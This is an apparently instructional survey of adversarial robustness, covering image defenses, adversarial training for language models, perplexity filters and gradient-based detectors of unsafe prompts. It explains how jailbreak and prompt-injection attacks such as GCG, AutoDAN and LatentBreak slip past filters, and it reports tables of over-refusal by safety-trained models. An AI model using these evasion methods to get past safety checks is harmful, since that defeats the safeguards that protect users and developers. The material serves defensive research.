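*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defense can spoil the gradient, and a remedy for each.

| Form | Cause | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The defense includes a step with no usable derivative, or is numerically unstable | Run the defense normally, but substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient |
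| Stochastic gradients | The defense changes the image or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | The defense repeats a computation many times, so the gradient grows or shrinks until it is useless | Rewrite the search in terms of another variable, so that the gradient need not pass through the loop |

The smooth approximation can be very crude. If a defense cleans up an image only slightly, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. Each step is then slightly inaccurate, but over many steps the search still finds an adversarial example.

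The study covered nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attackers, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, sometimes unintentionally. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training.

A tester can often spot the problem from the results. An attacker with gradients has strictly more information than one without, so if the attack without gradients does better, the gradient search is probably failing. An attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, and an attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. Alfarra and colleagues' results show the first of these warning signs. For one of their classifiers with the layer added, the best gradient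 attack left robust accuracy at 77%, while an attack that used only the classifier's scores lowered it to 72%.

### Nine repairs under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses that adjust the image or the network separately for each input, including the anti-adversary layer. The figures below are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 2/255 for the defense that corrects inner layers. Time is a multiple of the same classifier's time without the defense.

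| What the defense does to each input | Time | Originally reported | Under the new attacks | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the first guess (anti-adversary layer) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Makes random variations of the image look alike to a second network | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
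| Passes the classifier's inner values through a differential equation meant to be stable | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Lowers the score of an attack detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Lowers the score of a detector trained with the classifier | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Corrects values in the inner layers | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
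| Makes outputs agree across two variations of the image | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |

In the first five rows, the classifier already had adversarial training, and the defense made it slightly worse in four cases and no better in the fifth. In the last four rows, the classifiers started with little or no robustness. Removing noise gained 33.7 points, but it made classification 176 times slower, and the system still performed much worse than a classifier with ordinary adversarial training and no repair.

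The defense in the second row does nearly the reverse of the anti-adversary layer. It was based on the expectation that wrong predictions are less stable than right ones, so a push against every class would change mainly the wrong ones. Both approaches had produced gains under weaker tests.

Some of those gains arose because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when its attack fails. Several teams ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting images. The bare classifiers were already robust, so most of those images were unaltered. For the differential-equation defense, this method gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%, which fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also kept the altered images from failed attacks.

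They did not rule out that some future repair would work. One possibility they raised is a defense that adds more computation for the attacker than for the defender.

### Training on the attacker's images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a contest between two searches:

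min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the classifier's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the training images. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The inner search is for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer search is for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

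One training step starts with a small batch of images and their labels. For each image, the program picks a random starting point within the allowed changes and runs a gradient attack from there. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the limit is 8, each move raises or lowers the value by, say, 2, but the program keeps it between 92 and 108. After several moves, the program computes the parameter gradient on the resulting adversarial images, with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. With ten moves per image, a training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

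Unlike repairing an image, adversarial training changes the classifier's decision boundaries. It adds no component for an attacker to bypass, and the gradient stays usable, so testers can properly search for attacks on the defended classifier. The inner search might miss much worse changes to an image, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient attacks would not do much better.

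They reported a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and later tests have supported them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* measured 47% a year later, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, now lists the model at 44.0%.

The best classifier on the leaderboard in April 2026 labeled 73.7% of images correctly under attack and 93.7% of unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An ordinary classifier on the same leaderboard gets 94.8% of unaltered images right and 0% under attack. Despite years of work with larger networks and far more data, an attacker can still fool the best model on about a quarter of the images, with changes too small for most people to notice.

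Adding MeanSparse to this classifier seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 75.3%. As usual with such repairs, the gain disappeared when the attack was adapted to MeanSparse. Robust accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below that of the classifier alone.

Robust classifiers lose more ordinary accuracy than the leaderboard suggests, because the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the robust classifiers were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust were 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between similar designs was 17.5 points. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide that this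 loss of accuracy is too large.

### Penalizing the gradient

A cheaper relative of adversarial training skips the inner search. Input-gradient regularization adds a penalty to the training loss for every pixel value to which the loss is sensitive:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. If every term in the sum is small, a very small change to the image cannot raise the loss by much. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the idea to a 1992 method by Drucker and LeCun. The method is called double backpropagation because training requires the gradient of a gradient.

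*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids that extra calculation by estimating the penalty from the difference in loss between nearby inputs. Training on ImageNet took only 50% longer than ordinary training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports achieving over 90% of the robustness of the best adversarial training on ImageNet with 63% of the computation. The result depended heavily on smooth activation functions, the functions that neurons apply to their inputs.

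Like the anti-adversary layer, the penalty flattens the loss, but it does this for the correct label and while the weights can still change, so it can also move the boundaries. Like the layer, it can also fail by hiding the gradient without moving the boundaries. The 2019 method's designers therefore checked it with attacks that use no gradients. This risk is real for methods of this general kind. RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 0.26% for a 2020 classifier whose training regularized its Jacobian, the gradients of all its outputs.

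### Adversarial training for language models

For a chatbot, the developer wants a refusal whatever the wording of a harmful request. The training loss therefore has three parts:

L = log p(harmful answer | x̂) − log p(refusal | x̂) − log p(usual answer | ordinary prompt)

Here x̂ is a harmful request after the attack has altered it. Lowering this loss makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term helps keep the model useful, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score well.

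The main difficulty is producing enough attacks. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes, which take so long to find that training a model with seven billion weights needs more than 100 hours of GPU time. Using shorter suffixes may reduce this time. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones. They found that the protected length grows as the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would protect against suffixes about four times as long.

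Continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes small gradient steps in the numbers that represent each token, as an image attack does with pixels, instead of searching for tokens. The resulting numbers correspond to no real text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes these steps in the model's hidden states. It is not obvious that training on such inputs should help against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation from a simplified theoretical setting, in which larger changes to the token numbers during training lead to a tighter limit on the harm that real jailbreak prompts can do.

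*MixAT* (2025) combines the two approaches by first rewording a harmful request with ready-made persuasion strategies, then making continuous changes to the result. The table compares versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The last column shows the share of harmless prompts each version answers in a test of needless refusals.

| Training | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless prompts answered |
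|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT, version with fewest refusals | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT, version with most refusals | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes added | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped every attack of the kind it had trained on, but rewording the request with persuasion strategies still worked 65% of the time. MixAT did much better across the set of attacks, including several it had not trained on, but the model trained with it refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Refusals were more common on Llama3-8B, where the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0%. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences between methods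 mean little.

With images, the developer can specify in advance which changes the attacker may make and train against the worst of them, but no such list exists for the ways a person can phrase a request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that a model may refuse an elaborate optimized attack, then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. It argues that existing methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but start from too few kinds of prompt.

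To get more variety, they used a diffusion language model, which can work backward from a harmful answer to prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, kept the 16 that worked best against the model, and ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also prove that training on generated prompts can approximate training on the full range of real prompts, but only to the extent that the generated ones resemble what people write.

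## Perplexity filters for text prompts

Checking prompts before the model answers them takes less compute than adversarial training. One of the first checks researchers tried looks for text that a person would be unlikely to write. The suffixes GCG finds usually look like gibberish, and perplexity measures how unlikely they are.

### How perplexity exposes a suffix

For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

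PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model gives the tokens in a text. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, the same as if each token were drawn at random from 50 equally likely options.

The example below uses invented probabilities.

| Text | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
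|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary tokens | 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Four suffix tokens | 0.0001 each | 10,000 |
| All eight together | as above | 237 |

The ordinary tokens lower the average, so a longer request hides the suffix better. When 36 ordinary tokens of the same kind precede the four suffix tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 12.

A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of text separately and keeping the highest score. In the version that Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, describe, a window of W tokens slides along the prompt one token at a time:

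MaxPPL = max over t of exp(−(1/W) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ)), with i running from t to t + W − 1

A four-token window gives a perplexity of 10,000 for the suffix above, however long the request is. Some filters instead cut the prompt into separate blocks, which is less reliable. If the suffix starts halfway through a block, that block contains two ordinary tokens and two suffix tokens, and its perplexity falls to a few hundred.

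GCG's suffixes have high perplexity because the attack picks tokens only for their effect on the affirmation loss. At any point in a sentence, nearly all of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary are very unlikely to come next, so a search that ignores likelihood will mostly pick unlikely tokens.

Calculating perplexity requires no gradient. A model already computes token probabilities when it processes a prompt, so the filter can add almost no computation.

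### The two studies of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. They excluded prompts whose suffix was still GCG's starting row of exclamation marks. All the remaining attacks had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% of the attacks were above 1,000.

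A perplexity threshold alone still flagged too many harmless prompts, some of which had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were only a word or a short phrase, while GCG prompts are longer because they add a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On prompts not used in training, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to ordinary text.

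The second study, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by Jain and colleagues, tested filters on five open chatbots, using each chatbot to compute the perplexity of its own prompts. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with no suffixes, so by design the filter let all of those requests through and left the chatbot to refuse them. The filter that scored the whole prompt missed at most 1% of GCG attacks, and the one that scored ten-token blocks missed none. On harmless instructions, the two filters had average false positive rates of 6.3% and 8.9%, and the highest rate for any chatbot was 16%, with the ten-token filter.

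Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added a perplexity term to GCG's loss. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the ten-token filter only about 20% of the time. With more weight, it did worse than the harmful request with no suffix. A 10-token suffix worked better than a 20-token one. It jailbroke the model 52% of the time and passed the ten-token filter 32% of the time, so if the two were independent, about 17% of attempts would have done both.

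Jain and colleagues concluded that, with the search methods available at the time, evading a perplexity filter could be hard even for an attacker with full access. Image attacks can usually satisfy two goals at once, but GCG, which has to replace whole tokens, could not keep both the attack loss and the perplexity low. Jain and colleagues also thought that rejecting about one in ten harmless prompts would be unacceptable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

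### Harmless prompts with high perplexity

Perplexity rises with anything that is hard for the scoring model to predict. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's study was 997, so the extra letter would be enough to get the third sentence flagged.

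Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity for short prompts containing program code, mathematics, misspelled English, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns of false positives on code, mathematics and web addresses. A filter that works well on English instructions could therefore flag harmless prompts from programmers.

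How well a perplexity filter works for people who write in languages other than English depends heavily on which model computes perplexity. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a model trained on more varied text. GPT-2 did worse on multilingual text, which the study attributes to its mostly English training and less stable probability estimates for other languages. A defender could use a multilingual model but would have to recalibrate the threshold, because different models assign different perplexities to the same text.

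A filter can also look for a run of suspicious tokens instead of scoring the whole prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* labels each token, taking its neighbors into account, so one odd word counts for less than several in a row. This could reduce false alarms from typos, though a line of code can still look like an adversarial suffix.

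### Attacks in fluent text

A month after Jain and colleagues published their results, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a different search could produce a suffix that was effective and fluent. GCG starts with a fixed number of tokens and replaces them in any order, so a change near the beginning can make the text after it incoherent. AutoDAN writes its suffix from left to right, as a language model does, and scores each candidate token on how well it fits the text so far and how much it helps the jailbreak.

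The two goals conflict less than they might seem to, because some points in ordinary text have many natural continuations. Many words could follow "by", for example, so the attack can choose one that helps it. When the text so far ends in "by inject", almost the only natural continuation is "ing", so the attack uses that.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks against a filter that used Vicuna-13B to score the suffix. They set its threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The results below are for Vicuna-7B, on harmful requests that the attacks had not used to optimize their suffixes.

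| Attack | Suffix perplexity | Success with no filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The attack in the second row is similar to the adaptive attack that Jain and colleagues tried, and it also did poorly here. But on Guanaco, another open chatbot, it succeeded 69.6% of the time with the filter on, compared with 28% for the requests alone.

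AutoDAN's suffixes were easier to predict than most real prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases, and they found that this overstated success on Vicuna-7B by about 10%. Most of the attacks still succeeded after correcting for this.

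This failure differs from those of the image detectors, where an attacker could make an abnormal image look normal to the detector. AutoDAN's text is fluent, so its low perplexity is correct, but perplexity doesn't distinguish harmful requests in fluent English from harmless ones. Many of AutoDAN's suffixes resembled jailbreaks that people write, with fictional settings or detailed instructions about format.

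Fluent suffixes also worked better on models they had not been optimized for. AutoDAN suffixes optimized only on Vicuna-7B jailbroke GPT-3.5 66.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for GCG suffixes. A perplexity filter could therefore push attackers toward prompts that work better against other companies' models.

Some attacks that seem fluent still contain a few odd phrases. Mura and colleagues tested several of these attacks against a filter with a ten-token sliding window and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The table below shows success rates on Vicuna-13B. The AutoDAN in the table is a different attack with the same name, which evolves long, human-written jailbreak templates.

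| Attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG | 89.9% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, template version | 89.3% | 0% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 66.0% | 18.9% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| LatentBreak | 74.8% | 66.7% |

The template attack has a low average perplexity because most of its text is fluent, but measuring perplexity in windows reveals short stretches that are not fluent. PAIR and TAP produce prompts several times longer than the original request, which gives odd phrases more chances to appear. LatentBreak, the attack that Mura and colleagues designed, replaces a few words with close synonyms, and in this test it added only 6% to the length. It chooses the words using the model's hidden states and does not try to lower perplexity.

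The windowed filter looks stronger in these results than in the earlier tests, but its threshold is uncertain. Mura and colleagues set it using 600 harmless prompts from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and only three of those prompts (0.5%) scored above it. A different sample could easily have given a different threshold.

For human-written jailbreaks, the results have changed little since 2023. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six recent open models and tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The filter flagged no prompts in the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Each prompt-model pair appears once for each threshold, so there were far fewer than 346 different jailbreaks.

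The attacks in this test were static and got past the filter without being adapted to it. The choice of model mattered much more. With the filter in place, the jailbreaks worked 52% of the time on IBM's Granite 4.1, 11% on Microsoft's Phi-4, and at most 5% on the other four models.

### What fluency costs the attacker

A filter that fluent attacks can pass still limits which tokens an attacker can use. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. At some position, 1,000 of them would lower the affirmation loss, and 500 would be likely enough to pass the filter. If these two properties are unrelated, only about 10 tokens have both. The search must then test more candidates or settle for a weaker suffix. (These numbers are invented.)

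Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used this limit to compare attacks fairly. Researchers had been testing their attacks under different conditions, some allowing gibberish and some allowing far more computation. Boreiko and colleagues required every attack to stay below the same perplexity limit and counted the computation each one used.

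They did not use a neural network to measure perplexity, because scores from different networks are not comparable and it is hard to tell why a text scored high. They used an N-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting short sequences of tokens in a large collection of text, in this case about a trillion tokens. For sequences of two tokens, the estimate is

p(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times a appears

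Suppose, again with invented counts, that "the" appears 10 million times and "lock" follows it 2,000 times. The probability of "lock" after "the" is then 0.0002. When a prompt scores high, anyone can look up which pairs of tokens caused it. But this kind of model uses only neighboring tokens, so a sentence made of common pairs can score low even if it makes no sense as a whole.

Under this limit, attacks succeeded less often against safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search token by token, such as GCG, still did better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful prompts relied on rare pairs of tokens, including some typical of code or Reddit posts. A filter can't ban these pairs without also flagging the programmers and Reddit users who write them.

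How much a fluency limit reduces an attack's success depends on the target model. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's fluent prompts succeeded only 8.4 percentage points less often than unrestricted GCG, but Vicuna was an easy target even in 2023. The reduction should be larger on a model that few suffixes can jailbreak.

### Filters for documents and tool outputs

Developers can also use perplexity to look for prompt injections in the material an AI agent reads. The results are similar to those for jailbreaks. In Google's tests on Gemini 1.5, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text.

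*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on documents that a system searches to answer questions about finance. Clean documents had an average perplexity of 46.6, and poisoned ones averaged 154.1. Repeating the poisoned text removed this difference, because a language model can easily predict the second copy of a passage from the first. A sliding window should avoid this problem, since it still scores the first copy in full. An N-gram model should avoid it too, because its counts don't change when a passage is repeated. Neither would help if the poisoned text were already fluent.

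*MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that plants false entries in an agent's long-term memory. A GPT-2 filter checked each entry's perplexity before the agent stored it. The thresholds ranged from 75 to 200, far below those used against GCG. Strict thresholds stopped some older attacks but could do little against MemPoison's more natural entries without making the agent noticeably less useful.

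Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct adaptive test in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on 100 cases in which an agent reads a planted instruction, for example in an email or a product review. Half of the instructions were to do something harmful, such as make a payment, and half were to steal private data.

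Besides the perplexity filter, the defenses included a classifier trained to recognize injections and a language model asked to spot them. Three others changed the agent's prompt by adding a warning, marking off the outside text, or repeating the user's request after that text. Of the last two, one paraphrased the outside text and the other fine-tuned the agent on attacks. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and could add a string of tokens to the planted instruction. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense.

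Zhan and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama3-8B. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the tool outputs that contained a plain planted instruction, so the filter could not flag any of those. It caught 65% of the attacks when GCG generated the added string and 1% when the left-to-right AutoDAN did.

| Agent | Plain instruction, no defense | GCG string, with the filter | AutoDAN string, with the filter |
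|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 24% | 76% |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 22% | 61% |

On the Vicuna agent, the attack with the GCG string succeeded less often against the filter than a plain instruction did with no defense. A tester who tried only the GCG string would have concluded that the filter worked. With the fluent string, the attack succeeded more often against the filter on both agents than the plain instruction did with no defense.

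The test did not measure how often the defenses interfere with ordinary tasks, and it evaluated each defense only on its own. Zhan and colleagues suggest that combining all three detectors might catch more attacks, since an attacker would have to find one string that gets past all of them.

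## GradSafe: comparing a prompt's gradients with those of known harmful prompts

Perplexity filters miss harmful requests written in fluent English. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a signal that depends on the model's safety training. It computes how the model's weights would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely, and checks whether known harmful prompts produce a similar change.

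### How GradSafe scores a prompt

GradSafe uses the parameter gradient of the affirmation loss for the reply "Sure", not the input gradient used to compute each token's saliency. The parameter gradient has one value for each weight rather than each token, so GradSafe can flag a prompt but can't show which part of it is harmful.

Safety training makes a model unlikely to answer a harmful request with "Sure". To make that answer likely again, the weights would have to move in a direction that undoes some of the training. Xie and colleagues expected this direction to be similar across harmful requests but different for harmless ones.

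They prepared the detector in five steps:

1. Choose two harmful and two harmless reference prompts. The harmful ones were a request for fake news and a role-play prompt telling the model to ignore ethics. The harmless ones asked for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
2. Add the reply "Sure" to each prompt and run a backward pass to get the parameter gradient.
3. Cut the gradient of each weight matrix into its rows and columns. For the version of Llama-2 with seven billion weights, this gives 2,498,560 slices, each with at least 4,096 numbers.
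4. For each slice, average the gradients of the two harmful prompts and store the result as the reference.
5. Measure how well each of the four prompts matches the reference in each slice. Keep the slice if the average match for the harmful prompts is more than 1 higher than the average for the harmless ones.

The match is the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

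Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two gradients, not on their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The example below uses invented slices with only two weights each.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Harmful prompt 2 | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Reference (average of the two) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
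| Harmless prompt 1 | (−4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Harmless prompt 2 | (−3, −4) | (3, 4) |
| Average cosine, harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average cosine, harmless prompts | −0.57 | 0.99 |
| Gap | 1.56 | 0 |

The harmful prompts' gradients are equally similar to each other in both slices, but in slice B the harmless prompts' gradients are similar to them too, so GradSafe keeps only slice A. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, a gap above 1 requires the average for the harmless prompts to be negative. On Llama-2, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns had a gap above 1, or roughly 200,000 slices in total.

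To check a new prompt, GradSafe adds "Sure", runs one backward pass, and averages the cosine similarity over all the slices it kept. It flags the prompt if the average is above 0.25. In the example, a prompt with the gradient (1, 2) in slice A has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference, so GradSafe flags it. A prompt with the gradient (−2, 1) has a cosine of −0.32 and passes.

### Results in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two collections of prompts. ToxicChat contains messages from real chatbot users, and about 7% of its test set is harmful. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound harmful. It tests whether a model or detector reacts to alarming words rather than to what the user wants.

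In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes both across all thresholds. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest.

| Detector | ToxicChat: AUPRC | Precision | Recall | XSTest: AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
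| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 81.5% | 14.5% | 0.779 | 87.8% | 43.0% |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 61.4% | 14.8% | 0.713 | 83.5% | 33.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | – | 55.9% | 63.4% | – | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4, asked if the prompt is safe | – | 47.5% | 83.1% | – | 87.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2, asked the same | – | 24.1% | 82.2% | – | 50.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 74.4% | 39.6% | 0.889 | 81.3% | 82.5% |
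| GradSafe on Llama-2 | 0.755 | 75.3% | 66.7% | 0.936 | 85.6% | 95.0% |

GradSafe did better than Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognize unsafe content. GradSafe also used Llama-2, but with only four examples. When asked directly whether prompts were unsafe, Llama-2 flagged far too many harmless ones, so its gradients identified unsafe prompts more accurately than its answers did. GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

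Xie and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the cosine similarities so that it could give some slices more weight than others. This version, GradSafe-Adapt, raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. With 20% of the training data, it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on the full set.

Xie and colleagues ran several further tests that supported their explanation of why the method works. On a version of Llama-2 without safety training, the AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered it only slightly, from 0.936 to 0.914, but the neutral reply "I" lowered it to 0.687. Comparing the whole gradient at once, instead of selected slices, reduced the AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.755 to 0.633.

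The choice of harmful examples made some difference. With two drawn at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 and varied noticeably between draws. Using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the harmless examples had almost no effect.

These results provide little evidence of how well GradSafe detects jailbreaks, although Xie and colleagues call it a jailbreak detector in the paper's subtitle and use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. ToxicChat includes some jailbreaks, but the harmful prompts in XSTest are short, direct requests, and a safety-trained model would refuse many of them without a detector.

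### Other models and actual jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues later tested GradSafe on four models with ten kinds of jailbreak, none of them adapted to the detector. The AUROC, averaged over the attacks, was 0.81 on Llama-2 and 0.63 on Llama3-8B, but only 0.47 on Mistral-7B and 0.38 on Vicuna, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Weak safety training could explain part of this for Vicuna, which was easy to jailbreak, because GradSafe depends on a model's safety training. It is a less likely explanation for Llama3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also used the recommended GradSafe settings, which Xie and colleagues had chosen for Llama-2, so tuning them for each model might have improved the results.

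GradSafe's AUROC varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Llama-2, it was 0.98 for the template version of AutoDAN but only 0.25 for requests reworded with persuasion techniques. For an attack that combines handwritten templates with a random search for a suffix, it was 0.89 on Llama-2 and at most 0.07 on the other three models. On those three, nearly every jailbreak of this kind scored lower than nearly every harmless prompt.

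GradSafe raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful than SelfDefend, a detector that uses a second language model to judge prompts. With its threshold set on ordinary instructions, GradSafe had a false positive rate of 4% on similar instructions and 9% on questions containing words associated with violence, crime or other forbidden subjects. SelfDefend's rate rose from 4% to 55%. The test included only questions that the protected model did not refuse to answer.

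### What later gradient detectors changed

GradSafe's cosine depends on the sign of each gradient. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, argued that two harmful prompts can strongly affect the same weights in opposite directions, which GradSafe would count as a mismatch. Their detector, GradCoo, ignores the signs and compares only the sizes. For each component of the model, such as an attention head, it computes

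score = s_u / (s_u + s_s)

where s_u measures the overlap with the gradients of harmful examples and s_s the overlap with those of harmless ones. The average over all components is the prompt's score.

With the same four reference prompts as GradSafe, GradCoo raised the AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat and from 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest. Restoring the signs lowered GradCoo's AUPRC on XSTest to 0.575. The formula may explain part of this drop, because it gives erratic results when overlaps can be negative and the denominator can approach zero. The drop therefore isn't strong evidence that a gradient's direction is uninformative, especially since GradSafe did well using direction.

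Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *SafeQuant*, also ignored the signs, and kept only the positions of the largest gradients. SafeQuant works in four steps:

1. Add "Sure" to the prompt and compute the parameter gradients in the model's last five blocks of layers.
2. For each neuron, mark the 200 incoming connections with the largest gradients as 1 and all the others as 0.
3. Compress this pattern by splitting it into 16 parts and using a clustering method to summarize each part with 20 typical rows. This step is the quantization in the detector's name.
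4. Give the result to a classifier trained on prompts labeled safe or harmful.

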